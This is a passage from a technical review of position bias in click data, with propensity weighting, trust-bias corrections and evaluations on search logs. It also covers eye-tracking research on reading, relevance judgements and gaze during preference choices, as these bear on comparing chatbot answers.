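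It could still affect where they look, and so could the choice itself. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse position to follow people as they read and compared two answers. Of those who reread anything, 74.0% reread their chosen answer last. Layout can also affect where people look within an answer. In the side-by-side display that Chang and colleagues used to record gaze, a long answer overflows its box, so the reader has to scroll to see the end, as the students at Cornell did to reach the seventh result.

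## Correcting for position: examination models and propensity weighting

The rule that a clicked result is better than the skipped ones above it can only favor lower-ranked results over higher-ranked ones, so a ranker that learns from it tends to reverse the original order. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) raises this problem and proposes keeping every click but giving more weight to clicks on results that few people see. The weighting requires a model of how people come to click.

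### Two models of a click

Under the examination hypothesis, people click a result only if they look at it and find it relevant. In the simplest version, the position-based model, the chance of looking depends only on the position, and the chance of finding the result relevant depends only on the document and the query:

P(click) = P(examined | position) × P(relevant | document)

If 90% of searchers examine the first position and 20% would find a document relevant, 18% will click the document there. If only 20% examine the fifth position, 4% will click the same document there. The share of searchers who examine a position is its propensity.

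This model ignores the other results on the page, although someone who finds a good answer at the top has little reason to look further. In the cascade model, a searcher reads from the top, clicks the first worthwhile result and leaves. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the chances that each result is worthwhile, then

P(click at rank k) = (1 − r₁) × … × (1 − rₖ₋₁) × rₖ

When every result has a 50% chance of being clicked once examined, the first three get clicks from 50%, 25% and 12.5% of searchers. If the first result's chance falls to 10%, the third result's click rate rises to 22.5%, though neither the third result nor its position has changed.

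In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell, Zoeter and colleagues (2008) altered the rankings of a major search engine and recorded how clicks changed. The cascade model best explained clicks at the early ranks. The position-based model, as normally used, assumes that attention simply declines with rank, and this explained the data poorly.

The cascade model has problems too. It allows only one click per page, and the eye-tracking studies found that people rarely view results strictly in order. Most correction methods use the position-based model, partly because in a cascade the chance that someone examines a result depends on the relevance of the results above it, which is what the developer is trying to find out. Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Positional Attention for Debiasing Clicks*, point out that the assumptions behind both models generalise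 badly to results in a grid. Two chatbot answers side by side also have no obvious reading order beyond left to right.

### Weighting clicks by inverse propensity

Let p be the probability that a searcher examines a position, and r the probability that they find the document there relevant. Record c = 1 for a click and c = 0 for no click, then divide by p. Under the position-based model, c averages p × r, so

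average of c/p = (p × r)/p = r

The examination probability cancels. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it would equal r on average over many repetitions, although any single estimate may miss. This is inverse propensity weighting. Here it is for two documents, each with 1,000 views:

| Position | Share who examine it | Clicks | Raw click rate | Weight of each click | Corrected rate |
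|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 180 | 0.18 | 1.11 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 20% | 80 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.40 |

Only about 200 people looked at the fifth document, and 80 of them clicked it. Among people who looked, its click rate is twice the first document's. The first document's raw rate is more than twice the fifth's because the raw rates also count people who never looked.

Many queries are too rare for a developer to estimate a click rate for each document. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel get round this by estimating the quality of a whole ranking. They add up the ranks of the relevant results, so a ranking with relevant results in second and seventh place scores 9, and lower is better. The log doesn't show which results were relevant, only which ones got clicks. To score a new ranking, they therefore compute

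sum over clicked results of (rank in the new ranking) / (p at the position where the searcher saw it)

A searcher examines a relevant result with probability p. If they examine it, the result adds its rank divided by p to the sum, and otherwise it adds nothing, so on average it adds its rank. Irrelevant results get no clicks in this model and add nothing, so on average the sum equals the total rank of the relevant results. A ranker can learn by minimising this sum over the whole log, even if no query occurs twice.

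The sum includes only clicked results. This helps because the log can't show whether the searcher rejected an unclicked result or never saw it. However, p, the probability that a searcher looks at a result, must be above zero for every relevant result, because no weight can recover clicks on a result nobody looks at.

The correction also makes estimates noisier. In the example, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 0.013 for the first document and 0.043 for the fifth. At a position that only 1% of people examine, one accidental click would count as 100. Developers often limit this by setting a minimum value for p, which is called clipping. Clipping reduces the noise but brings back some of the position bias. A minimum of 0.4 would halve the weight of clicks on the fifth document and lower its corrected rate to 0.20, the same as the first document's.

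Underestimating p causes a larger error than overestimating it by the same factor. According to *Model-based Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022), the relative error for each relevant result is the true propensity minus the assumed one, divided by the assumed one. Suppose the true propensity at rank 5 is 20%. A developer who assumes 10% gets a corrected rate of 0.80, which is 100% too high, while one who assumes 40% gets 0.20, which is 50% too low.

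Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel found the same asymmetry when they simulated clicks on search results that human judges had rated. Overestimating small propensities still gave better rankings than ignoring position, but underestimating them could do harm. With few clicks, the ranker that ignored position did better than the weighted one, because its estimates were less noisy. Its performance then stayed flat as they added clicks, because more data reduces noise but not bias. The weighted ranker kept improving and approached the quality of one trained on the human ratings, even though about a third of the simulated clicks were on irrelevant results.

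### Estimating the propensities

The most direct way to estimate propensities is to show the same result in different positions. If a document gets clicks from 18% of searchers in first place and from 4% when the search engine swaps it into fifth, its relevance is the same in both places, so people must examine fifth place 22% as often as first (4/18). This ratio is all the correction needs, because multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change which ranking scores best. But some searchers see a worse page during the experiment.

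*Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2019) uses existing differences between rankings instead of deliberately swapping results. A search company often runs several rankers at once to compare them, and these may put the same document at different ranks for the same query. The developer can then compare the document's click rates at those ranks as if someone had moved it deliberately. This works only if the document's rank changed for reasons unrelated to how much the searchers wanted it. If the engine moved it up for people likely to want it, the higher click rate would partly reflect their interest.

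A developer can also learn the propensities and the ranker together from ordinary logs, as Ai, Bi and colleagues (2018) do in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation*. Their method uses the current estimates of relevance and propensity to correct each other. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) objects that this kind of method needs an accurate model of relevance, which is as hard to get as a good ranker.

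All three approaches usually produce one propensity per position, for an average searcher. Niu, Yan and Wen (2025), in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, argue that browsing habits vary too much between people for this to be safe, and derive weights that account for the user.

### When position and relevance cannot be told apart

Learning everything from ordinary logs can fail completely. Suppose document A always appears first and gets clicks from 18% of searchers, while document B always appears second and gets clicks from 9%. If 90% of people examine the first position, A's relevance is 0.20, but B's could be almost anything:

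| Share who examine position 2 | Implied relevance of B | Better document |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | A |
| 45% | 0.20 | Neither |
| 30% | 0.30 | B |

All three rows predict the clicks perfectly, so more page views with the same ranking would not help to choose between them. Statisticians call such a model unidentifiable. If the engine showed A in second place for a while and 6% of searchers clicked it there, the developer would know that people examine the second position a third as often as the first, which fits only the last row.

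In *Identifiability Matters*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked out when this problem arises. They use a graph with a dot for each position and a line between two positions if the same document has appeared in both for the same query. The data determine relevance, up to a common scale, if and only if the lines connect all the dots, directly or through other positions. For example, if one document has appeared in positions 1 and 2 and another in positions 2 and 3, all three positions are linked, even if no other document has moved.

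When the dots are not connected, Chen and colleagues suggest either swapping just enough documents to connect them or assuming that people examine two positions equally often. Making that assumption requires no new data but introduces an error if it is wrong. They also show that the dots are more likely to be disconnected when a developer accounts for other causes of bias, such as device type or how a result is displayed, because each combination needs its own dot and the same amount of data has to connect more of them.

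In industry, developers often use two-tower models, in which one network scores the document and another scores the position. The model adds the two scores and converts the sum to a click probability. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, show that such models can separate the effects of document and position even if the same document never appears at different positions. Sufficiently similar documents must do so instead, which works because the first network has to give similar documents similar scores. The paper also explains part of why these models got worse as the search engine that collected the clicks got better. A good engine rarely puts a poor document at the top, so there may be little overlap between the documents shown at different positions. The engine's ranking can also amplify the model's errors if the model describes users imperfectly.

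Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. The software library *CLAX* (2025) can fit click models to billions of query-document pairs on a single graphics processor. But a close fit to the logged clicks doesn't solve the identifiability problem, because all three rows of the table above fit equally well.

### Trust bias and the affine correction

Up to this point, everyone who clicks a result has found it relevant. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel also allow for mistakes. Suppose that people who examine a relevant result click it with probability ε₊, and people who examine an irrelevant one click it with probability ε₋. Weighting by 1/p then gives an average of

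ε₊ × r + ε₋ × (1 − r) = (ε₊ − ε₋) × r + ε₋

The corrected rate rises with r but doesn't equal it, so better documents get higher corrected rates as long as ε₊ and ε₋ are the same at every position. Trust bias breaks this condition because it makes ε₋ higher near the top of the page.

*Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, 2019) estimated the two probabilities for each rank in search logs from Gmail and Google Drive. When people examined a relevant result, they clicked it at almost the same rate at every rank. They clicked irrelevant results by mistake much more often at the top than lower down. But the model inferred examination, relevance and trust from the clicks and the features of each result, and no one checked what these users looked at or wanted.

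With trust bias, the chance of a click becomes

P(click) = α × r + β, where α = p × (ε₊ − ε₋) and β = p × ε₋

Multiplying clicks by a weight w gives wαr + wβ on average. The term wβ remains even for a document with no relevance at all, so no choice of weight works for every document. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, prove that weighting cannot remove trust bias and propose subtracting β before dividing:

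average of (c − β)/α = (αr + β − β)/α = r

The name "affine correction" comes from the mathematical term for an operation that shifts and scales a number. If there is no trust bias and people click every relevant result they examine, β is 0 and α equals p, so the formula reduces to ordinary propensity weighting.

The shift can change which document scores higher. Suppose the first document from the earlier example, with 180 clicks per 1,000 views at rank 1, is compared with a new one that gets 30 per 1,000 at rank 5. Suppose also that people click every relevant result they examine, plus 10% of the irrelevant results they examine at rank 1 and 2% at rank 5.

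| Correction | Document at rank 1 | Document at rank 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Propensity weighting | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Agarwal and colleagues' weights | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Affine correction | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Agarwal and colleagues multiply each weight by ε₊/(ε₊ + ε₋), the chance that a click is on a relevant result if half of all results are relevant. In this example, their method narrows the gap but keeps the wrong order, which the affine correction reverses. The affine correction also uses views without a click (−0.11 each at rank 1), because a document in a position that attracts mistaken clicks should get some clicks whatever its quality.

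In simulations that included trust bias, Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke's method came closer to the best possible ranking than earlier corrections did. But the simulated clicks came from a known formula, which real users may not follow.

### Results on real logs

The first live test was small and used a search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21. They then trained two rankers on about 7,200 clicks, one with propensity weights and one without. They mixed both rankers' results in a single list and counted which ranker's results got more clicks. The weighted ranker won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

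At Gmail, Agarwal and colleagues ran each of their rankers on roughly 100 million queries. The ranker that allowed for trust bias raised the share of searches with a click by 0.33% (margin of error 0.28%), relative to a ranker with propensities from random swaps. A third ranker, which learned its propensities from ordinary logs and did not allow for trust bias, raised it by 0.26% (margin of error 0.40%). The two gains are too close for the test to show whether allowing for trust bias made the difference.

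In 2022, Zou and colleagues released a much larger dataset from Baidu, the Chinese search engine, with more than 1.2 billion search sessions and expert relevance ratings for 397,572 query-document pairs. They tested four standard corrections for position bias, and none ranked documents significantly better overall than a model trained on uncorrected clicks.

Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, suspected that the experiments were at fault. The original team had taken its position-bias figures from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's data. More than a fifth of the entries were placeholders, such as a "what other people searched" box. Even a random ordering of the test documents scored higher than any of the published models.

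So they cleaned the data, trained a better language model to represent the documents, and repeated the comparison with about 1.8 million sessions. Their main score adds up the expert ratings of the top ten documents, giving less weight to lower positions. They tried pointwise losses, which train the model on each result separately, as well as listwise and LambdaRank losses, which compare results on the same page.

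| Training loss | Without correction | With position correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 7.55 | 7.44 to 7.66, depending on the method |
| Listwise | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| LambdaRank | 8.23 | 8.22 |

Correcting for position raised or lowered the score by at most about 0.11. Switching from the pointwise loss to LambdaRank, without any correction, raised it by 0.69. When whole language models were trained on the clicks instead, the corrections had larger but inconsistent effects. The best model scored 8.48 without correction, and adding propensity weights lowered its score to 7.45. Only one model of each kind was trained, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

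Baidu's users had a position bias, and four ways of estimating it gave similar results. All the pointwise corrections improved click prediction, but this didn't help the models rank documents as the experts did. BM25, a decades-old formula based on matching words, scored 9.54 and beat every model that learned from clicks, including those that received the BM25 score as an input.

Hager, Deffayet and colleagues offer several explanations without settling on one. The most convincing explanation for BM25's lead is that the training and test documents differed. The models learned from the ten results that users saw, whereas the experts also rated documents from much further down Baidu's list of candidates. BM25 matches words, which is a good way to reject documents on the wrong subject, but the models saw few such documents in the click data. The experts may also have wanted different things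 from the users, who had a purpose in mind and had perhaps already tried several searches.

The live tests measured success by users' clicks and the Baidu test used expert ratings, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Correcting clicks for position bias can better estimate what people will click when they see it, but this may not be what an expert would recommend.

Later results are not very different. *RewardRank* (2025), which learns to predict whether a page will get any clicks, reached 8.42 on the Baidu test, 0.19 above uncorrected LambdaRank but still below BM25. The data also include dwell time, which Hager, Deffayet and colleagues left out. They report that one team in a 2023 competition found that ignoring clicks on items displayed only briefly helped, but no one separated the effect of this step from that of the team's other changes.

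### What an eye tracker adds

All of these methods estimate whether people saw a result. An eye tracker largely removes the need for that estimate. If it shows that 200 of 1,000 searchers looked at the fifth result and 80 of those 200 clicked it, the developer can calculate a click rate of 0.40 among those who looked, without swapping results or estimating a propensity.

Some bias would remain, because people who reach the fifth result may be those whom the first four disappointed. The 0.40 would then describe them and not searchers in general. Trust bias would also remain, since it affects what people do after they look, but gaze makes it easier to measure. A developer could take one document that has appeared at several ranks and check whether people who looked at it clicked it more often when it ranked near the top.

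Propensity weighting works for clicks because looking and clicking are separate events. Reading a chatbot's answer and copying it are also separate, and ImplicitRM, a method for training reward models, applies propensities to actions like copying. If the label is looking time, one measurement has to serve as both the exposure and the outcome. In the earlier example, the user spent 40 seconds on the left answer and 15 on the right. If an eye tracker confirms that they looked at both, the probability of examination is 1 for each answer, and dividing by 1 leaves the times unchanged.

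Showing the two answers in both orders and averaging the times would still remove the effect of position, but not the effects of length or difficulty. A search engine can move a document from first place to fifth without changing it, but cutting a 160-word answer to 60 words makes it a different answer, which people might like more or less for reasons other than length.

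## Eye movements during reading: interest, difficulty and relevance

How long a person looks at a text depends in large part on its wording. People tend to spend longer on a word if it is long, rare or hard to predict, or if it is in a confusing sentence, whether or not they like what they are reading.

### What the word-level measures capture

The sentence "The old man the boats" trips many people up. They take "man" as a noun, reach "the boats" without having met a verb, and go back to find that "man" is the verb. Suppose a reader's eyes stop on "boats" for 220 milliseconds and again for 120, jump back to "man" for 180, and return to "boats" for 200 before moving on to the next sentence. Four common measures give four different times for "boats":

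| Measure | What it adds up | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | The first stop on "boats" | 220 ms |
| Gaze duration | All stops on "boats" before the eyes first leave it | 340 ms |
| Total reading time | All stops on "boats", including the return | 540 ms |
| Go-past time | Everything until the eyes move on, including the stop on "man" | 720 ms |

Go-past time is the longest because it includes the time spent looking back at "man", but it can't show why the reader looked back. Someone who liked the phrase and went back to enjoy it could leave exactly the same record.

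*Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026), which analyses all of these measures except go-past time, removes skipped words from its eye-tracking data. A developer who instead adds up the time spent on a whole answer would in effect count each skipped word as zero, so the total would depend on how many words people skip as well as how long they spend on the rest.

### Predictability and the reader

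Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

According to surprisal theory, less predictable words take more effort to process. A word with a one in two chance of coming next has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a one in 1,024 chance has 10 bits. *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* (2022) describes surprisal as a strong predictor of reading time across many earlier studies. A simpler version, unigram surprisal, ignores context and depends only on how common the word is. *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (2026) notes that researchers regularly include it in models of reading time.

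*Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) found a link between surprisal and reading time in every language tested, across five language families. The relationship was linear, so an increase in surprisal from 2 to 3 bits adds as much reading time as an increase from 9 to 10.

Suppose each bit of surprisal adds 3 milliseconds to the time spent reading a word. Making every word of a 160-word answer 2 bits less predictable would then add about one second to a 40-second reading, while adding 100 words would add 25 seconds at four words a second. At that rate, length would affect reading time far more than predictability. But confusing text can also add time by making readers go back, as "boats" did.

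A word's surprisal depends heavily on how much of the earlier text is available. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) used a language model to calculate surprisal for 12 short Spanish passages that 45 people had read. When the model had all the preceding text, average surprisal was 4.64 bits, equivalent to a one in 25 chance. When it had only the previous three words, the average was 7.48 bits, or about one in 180. A person who skips the opening of an answer may also lack context, and slow down at words that the opening would have made more predictable.

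Small differences in fixation length are hard to detect in one person. Gwizdka, Hosseini and colleagues recorded 24 people reading news stories for *Temporal Dynamics of Eye-Tracking and EEG During Reading and Relevance Decisions*. The average fixation lasted 239 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 91. If the 140 or so fixations in a 40-second reading vary independently, their average has a standard error of about 8 milliseconds, so one reading can't reliably reveal a difference of 5 milliseconds.

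People tend to read faster and skip more words when they read a text for the second time, as *Déjà Vu?* (2025) notes. A user who returns to a favourite answer might therefore spend less time on it than on a new one they like less.

Buscher, Dengel and van Elst (2008) point out in *Eye Movements as Implicit Relevance Feedback* that a person may stare at a document while thinking about something else, so they analysed only eye movements typical of reading or skimming. This filters out blank stares, but perhaps not people whose eyes keep following the lines while their minds wander.

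Pupil size is an ambiguous sign of interest because pupils also widen with mental effort and respond to light. Gwizdka and colleagues controlled the lighting in the room, showed white text on a black background and compared each person's pupils with that person's own average. Someone reading a chatbot's answer on a phone outdoors would be much harder to measure.

### Turning gaze into a search query

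Despite these complications, computer scientists have tried for more than twenty years to infer relevance from gaze. *Information Retrieval by Inferring Implicit Queries from Eye Movements*, by Hardoon, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, describes a 2005 prototype by Puolamäki and colleagues for finding scientific articles. The prototype combined gaze with collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's interests from those of other people, and did not use the text of the articles.

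*Inferring Relevance from Eye Movements* (Salojarvi, Puolamaki and colleagues, 2005) supplied data for a public competition, recorded as people read a question followed by ten news headlines. One headline answered the question, four were relevant but didn't answer it, and five were irrelevant. Entrants had to tell the three kinds apart, and calling every headline irrelevant would have been right half the time. Pfeiffer, Saffari and Juffinger, who won the part of the *Eye Movement Challenge* (2005) that used ready-made gaze features, found that people looked back more often at relevant sentences.

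Hardoon and colleagues then tried to infer a search query from gaze alone. They gave each of ten researchers ten topics, such as dinosaurs, and for each topic showed them ten short Wikipedia extracts, about half of them on that topic. For every fixation, they recorded 22 features of the eye movement, such as its duration and the length of the jump before it, and four features of the word, such as its length and rarity.

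For topics where they knew the right answers, they calculated how much weight each word should have in a search. "Fossil", for instance, would get a high weight for dinosaurs. They then trained a model to predict these weights:

weight of a word = f(how people looked at it, features of the word)

For a new topic, the model converted people's gaze into word weights. A document's score was the sum of the weights of its words, with more credit for words that were frequent in that document but rare elsewhere. Hardoon and colleagues used these scores to rank 244 documents that the model had not seen, usually including ten on the topic. Average precision is 100% if all the relevant documents come first:

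| Source of the word weights | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random ranking, for most topics | 6.1% |
| Word features only | 29.6% |
| Word features and gaze | 39.8% |
| Known topic labels | 86.1% |

The fair comparison is between the two middle rows, because both models had the same word features and training examples. Adding gaze improved the ranking on 23 of the 25 topics. Precision rose from 10.5% to 52.2% for film but fell from 19.3% to 17.8% for astronomy.

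Hardoon and colleagues suggest that gaze did not help on some topics because some people may have been interested enough to read most of a document, when they only needed to read until they could judge its relevance. The important words would then not have stood out, so greater interest would have made relevance harder to infer.

In a separate test, a model trained on people's stated judgements of the extracts had an average precision of 61.8%, and adding gaze raised this to 64.4%. These judgements, made with a button press after each extract, were therefore much more useful than a detailed record of how people had read it. The study tested new topics but not new readers, since the same ten people supplied the gaze for training and testing.

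Ajanki and colleagues continued this work in 2009. According to Gwizdka and colleagues, the most useful features in that study were regressions and first fixations.

### Reading or skimming

Other researchers studied whether people were reading or skimming, rather than how they looked at individual words. Buscher and colleagues wrote a program that scores each jump of the eyes. A forward jump of up to 11 letters adds 10 points to a reading score and 5 to a skimming score, while a jump of 12 to 21 letters adds 5 to reading and 10 to skimming. Backward jumps subtract points from both. The program then labels each line as read, skimmed or neither, according to which scores pass a threshold.

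In one study, 19 people rated 16 one-screen texts for relevance to a task. The measure for each page was the length of the lines a person had read, as a share of the length of all the lines they had read or skimmed. Among pages that people had mostly skimmed, with a share below 20%, irrelevant ones were about three times as common as relevant ones. The analysis left out the 64 ratings in the two middle categories, which would have been harder to tell apart.

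Some people read nearly everything, so Buscher and colleagues also adjusted the shares for each reader. If someone's shares ranged from 60% to 100%, a page with 80% counted as halfway. This removes differences in habit but requires several pages from each reader, so it would not work for a new user's first answer.

*Query expansion using gaze-based feedback on the subdocument level* (2008) used the passages people had read to add terms to a search query and reorder the results. *Attentive Documents* (2012) reports two studies of gaze and perceived relevance. According to a summary by Gwizdka and colleagues, the length of text people read was the strongest indicator of relevance, while fixation duration was unrelated to it. A system that needs to know which passages a person read may therefore gain little from measuring fixation duration.

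Moe, Jensen and Larsen, in *A Qualitative Look at Eye-tracking for Implicit Relevance Feedback*, found a similar pattern in a freer setting. Six people searched Wikipedia, chose among set tasks and rated the sections they opened. The researchers watched replays of their gaze and noted when they read thoroughly, with many fixations on each line. Thorough reading made up 69% of the time people spent on relevant sections and 28% of the time on irrelevant ones. All six people showed this difference, but its size varied with the task:

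| Task | Thorough reading, relevant sections | Thorough reading, irrelevant sections |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | 77% | 15% |
| Gathering information | 70% | 34% |
| Making a decision | 60% | 38% |

The gap was smallest for decisions, perhaps because people had to weigh several alternatives and read the ones they rejected. Choosing between two chatbot answers is more like making such a decision than finding a fact.

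Total viewing time was less consistent. The six participants spent an average of 3.5 seconds per line on relevant sections and 1.1 on irrelevant ones, but one of them spent slightly longer on the irrelevant ones. That person also supplied 22 of the 36 irrelevant ratings, so the averages partly compare different people. Regressions showed no clear pattern, unlike in the headline competition.

### Short news stories and longer articles

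In a more controlled test by Gwizdka and colleagues, each of 24 participants saw a factual question, such as which Russian fleet the submarine Kursk belonged to, followed by three news stories. One story contained the answer. The others were either on the same topic without the answer or on a different topic. After each story, participants pressed a key to say whether it answered the question.

A classifier predicted these responses from gaze and pupil size over the whole story, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.78. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen relevant story higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so random guessing would give 0.5. The accuracy of 69 to 71% is less impressive, because about two thirds of the stories lacked the answer, so always guessing "no" would have been right nearly as often.

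The stories averaged 178 words, but people spent only 10.4 seconds on each, enough to read about 42 words at four words a second. So participants were mostly scanning for an answer and stopping once they could decide. This makes a relevant story easy to recognise from their eye movements, because they scan until they reach the answer and then begin to read closely.

The timing of the signal fits this explanation. The AUC from two seconds of gaze was 0.56 at the beginning of a story, barely better than chance, but rose to 0.70 in the middle and 0.80 at the end. The most useful features were measures of pupil size, which did not differ between relevant and irrelevant stories at first but differed clearly by the end. Some of this may reflect the act of reaching a decision, although the researchers removed the last 200 milliseconds to exclude the key-press movement.

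Bhattacharya, Rakshit and colleagues (2020) used similar stories but a different method in *Relevance Prediction from Eye-movements Using Semi-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*. They treated the path of the eyes as a picture and used image classification to predict whether people had found a story relevant.

*Implicit Estimation of Paragraph Relevance From Eye Movements* tested whether such results extend to longer texts. It recorded the eye movements of 24 students in Germany, nearly all reading in a second language. They read 12 short news stories and 12 Wikipedia articles of five to seven paragraphs, then marked every paragraph that answered a given question. The models used 17 features, and one of the most useful was the area the eyes covered relative to the time spent.

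On the news stories, the best model reached an F1 score of 0.68 in one test. F1 combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Participants had marked 37% of these stories as relevant, so a model that labeled every story relevant would score about 0.54. When the test included only on-topic stories that lacked the answer, the models could not identify the ones participants had still marked as relevant.

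On the Wikipedia articles, the best F1 score was below 0.5, compared with about 0.42 for labeling every paragraph relevant. The paper suggests that relevant paragraphs were hard to tell from irrelevant ones because they all came from an article on the right topic. The paragraphs were also shorter, so each supplied less gaze data. People could return to a paragraph, but the model used only the longest visit.

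Gaze best distinguishes texts that people read from texts they quickly dismiss, so it may be of little use for ranking two competent chatbot answers that are both on topic.

The published scores may also overstate how well the models would work for new users. Both studies divided their recordings into training and test sets without keeping each reader's recordings together, so the training set usually included other recordings of the same person, as well as recordings of other people reading the same text. With only 12 news stories, a model could partly learn the eye movements that a particular story produces and associate them with its usual rating.

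### When slow reading is ambiguous

Suppose two people spend 30 seconds on a paragraph about pension rules, and both return twice to the middle sentence. One finds the sentence useful and wants to remember it, while the other cannot understand it. Their first fixations, go-past times and total reading times could all match.

The effect of relevance on gaze can even reverse with the task. Gwizdka and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Balatsoukas and Ruthven in which people thought aloud as they judged descriptions of documents. They made more and longer fixations on the irrelevant descriptions. In studies without thinking aloud, irrelevant documents required the least mental effort. A likely reason is that explaining why something is unsuitable takes more thought than passing over it.

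To separate the causes, a researcher could model reading time as

time = a × length + b × difficulty + c × interest

Suppose readers rate one text 5 for both difficulty and interest, rate another text of the same length 2 for both, and spend 12 seconds longer on the first. If each point of difficulty adds b seconds and each point of interest adds c seconds, then 3b + 3c = 12. Difficulty could explain the whole gap (b = 4, c = 0), or interest could (b = 0, c = 4), and testing more readers on the same two texts would not show which. A third text of the same length that was equally difficult but dull would help. If people read it as slowly as the first text, interest added nothing.

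The relevance experiments matched gaze to judgements of relevance, without separate ratings of how difficult and how interesting people found the same text. Even when a classifier succeeds, we therefore can't tell how much of its signal came from interest.

Correcting for the words is easier, because a developer can calculate their length, frequency and surprisal without asking anyone. Subtracting the reading time these predict would leave a remainder that reflects interest, but also confusion, tiredness and prior knowledge. Correcting for each person's average reading speed would not remove the effect of prior knowledge, because a lawyer and a first-time tenant may read at the same speed in general but at very different speeds on a paragraph of contract law.

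Knowing what a reader wants would make slow reading easier to interpret. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024) tries to infer from gaze whether a person is looking for specific information or reading for general comprehension. In *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, Hadar, Shubi and colleagues (2025) try to recover the goal itself, using language models given both the text and the eye movements. A chatbot user has usually typed the question already, and both answers being compared respond to it, so recovering the question from gaze would not show which answer the user preferred.

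## Gaze during a choice: whether looking causes liking

When people choose between two things, they tend to look longer at the one they pick. They may look longer at what they already like, or looking at something may make them like it more. They may also decide first and then look at their choice while they press a button. Gaze measures an existing preference only in the first case. If looking causes liking, a developer can change what people like by changing what they look at. If people look at their choice after deciding, gaze adds no information beyond the choice itself.

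### The gaze cascade

*Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference* (2003), by Shimojo, Simion and colleagues, argues that looking and liking reinforce each other. In the main experiment, five people saw 19 pairs of faces and pressed a key to choose the face they found more attractive in each pair, with no time limit. Other volunteers had rated the faces beforehand, and the ratings within a pair differed by at most a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

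The researchers aligned the recordings at the key press and worked backwards, calculating how often people were looking at the face they went on to choose. The share started at about half and rose to 83% over the last second or so. They named this rise the gaze cascade.

The climb was smaller when one face was clearly more attractive and larger when people compared unfamiliar abstract shapes. Shimojo and colleagues concluded that gaze helps settle a choice when people have only a weak preference. A weaker climb also appeared when people had to pick the rounder face or the less attractive one. When picking the less attractive face, people ended up looking mostly at the face they liked less, so gaze just before a response isn't always a sign of liking.

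A second experiment controlled how long people looked at each face. Two faces that a participant had rated almost equally alternated on the screen, one for 900 milliseconds at a time and the other for 300, so after six rounds one had been visible for 5.4 seconds and the other for 1.8. The participant followed the faces with their eyes and then chose between them.

| Condition | Chose the face shown for longer |
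|---|---|
| Faces on the left and right, 2 rounds | 51.2% |
| Faces on the left and right, 6 rounds | 59.0% |
| Faces on the left and right, 12 rounds | 59.2% |
| Faces at the top and bottom, 6 rounds | 60.2% |
| Faces at the sides, eyes kept on the centre, 6 rounds | 49.8% |
| Both faces in the centre, 6 rounds | 45.8% |
| Choosing the rounder face, 6 rounds | 51.8% |

When one face was shown three times as long as the other over enough rounds, people chose it about 59% of the time. Longer viewing had no such effect when people kept their eyes still, which suggests that exposure alone is not enough and that moving the eyes to a face matters. But each condition had only 10 to 15 participants, and the researchers compared each result with 50%, not with the other conditions. The 59% result also applies only to faces that people liked about equally to begin with.

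### Drift-diffusion and the attentional model

Drift-diffusion models describe how looking could tilt a choice. They assume that a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them strongly enough. A running total, x, starts at 0. If it reaches +1 the person picks the left option, and if it reaches −1 they pick the right one. Each millisecond, x changes by

d × (r_left − r_right) + noise

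Here r_left and r_right are the values this person places on the two options, and d sets the speed. When the values are far apart, x moves quickly to one barrier. When they are close, the choice takes longer and depends largely on noise.

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, made the change depend on gaze. While the person looks at the left option, x changes by

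d × (r_left − θ × r_right) + noise

and while they look at the right option, it changes by

d × (θ × r_left − r_right) + noise

The model multiplies the value of whichever option the person is not looking at by θ, a number between 0 and 1. If θ is 1, gaze has no effect and the model is the same as the ordinary one.

To estimate θ, Krajbich and colleagues asked 39 hungry students to rate 70 snacks and then make 100 choices between pairs of them, knowing that they would eat one of the snacks they chose. The model best fit half of these choices with θ at 0.3, d at 0.0002 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per millisecond. By this estimate, a snack counts for 30% of its value while the person looks at the other one. Separate estimates for each student averaged 0.52 and varied widely.

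Suppose someone has rated both snacks 5. Looking left adds an average of 0.0002 × (5 − 0.3 × 5), or 0.0007, to x every millisecond, and looking right subtracts the same amount. If they look left for 600 milliseconds and right for 300, x will average 0.42 − 0.21 = 0.21, which favors the left snack even though the ratings are equal. The noise over 900 milliseconds has a standard deviation of 0.6, so x will be above zero only about 64% of the time, ignoring decisions made before then.

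If they go on looking in the same proportions until they decide, the tilt grows. With m as the average change in x per millisecond and s as the standard deviation of the noise,

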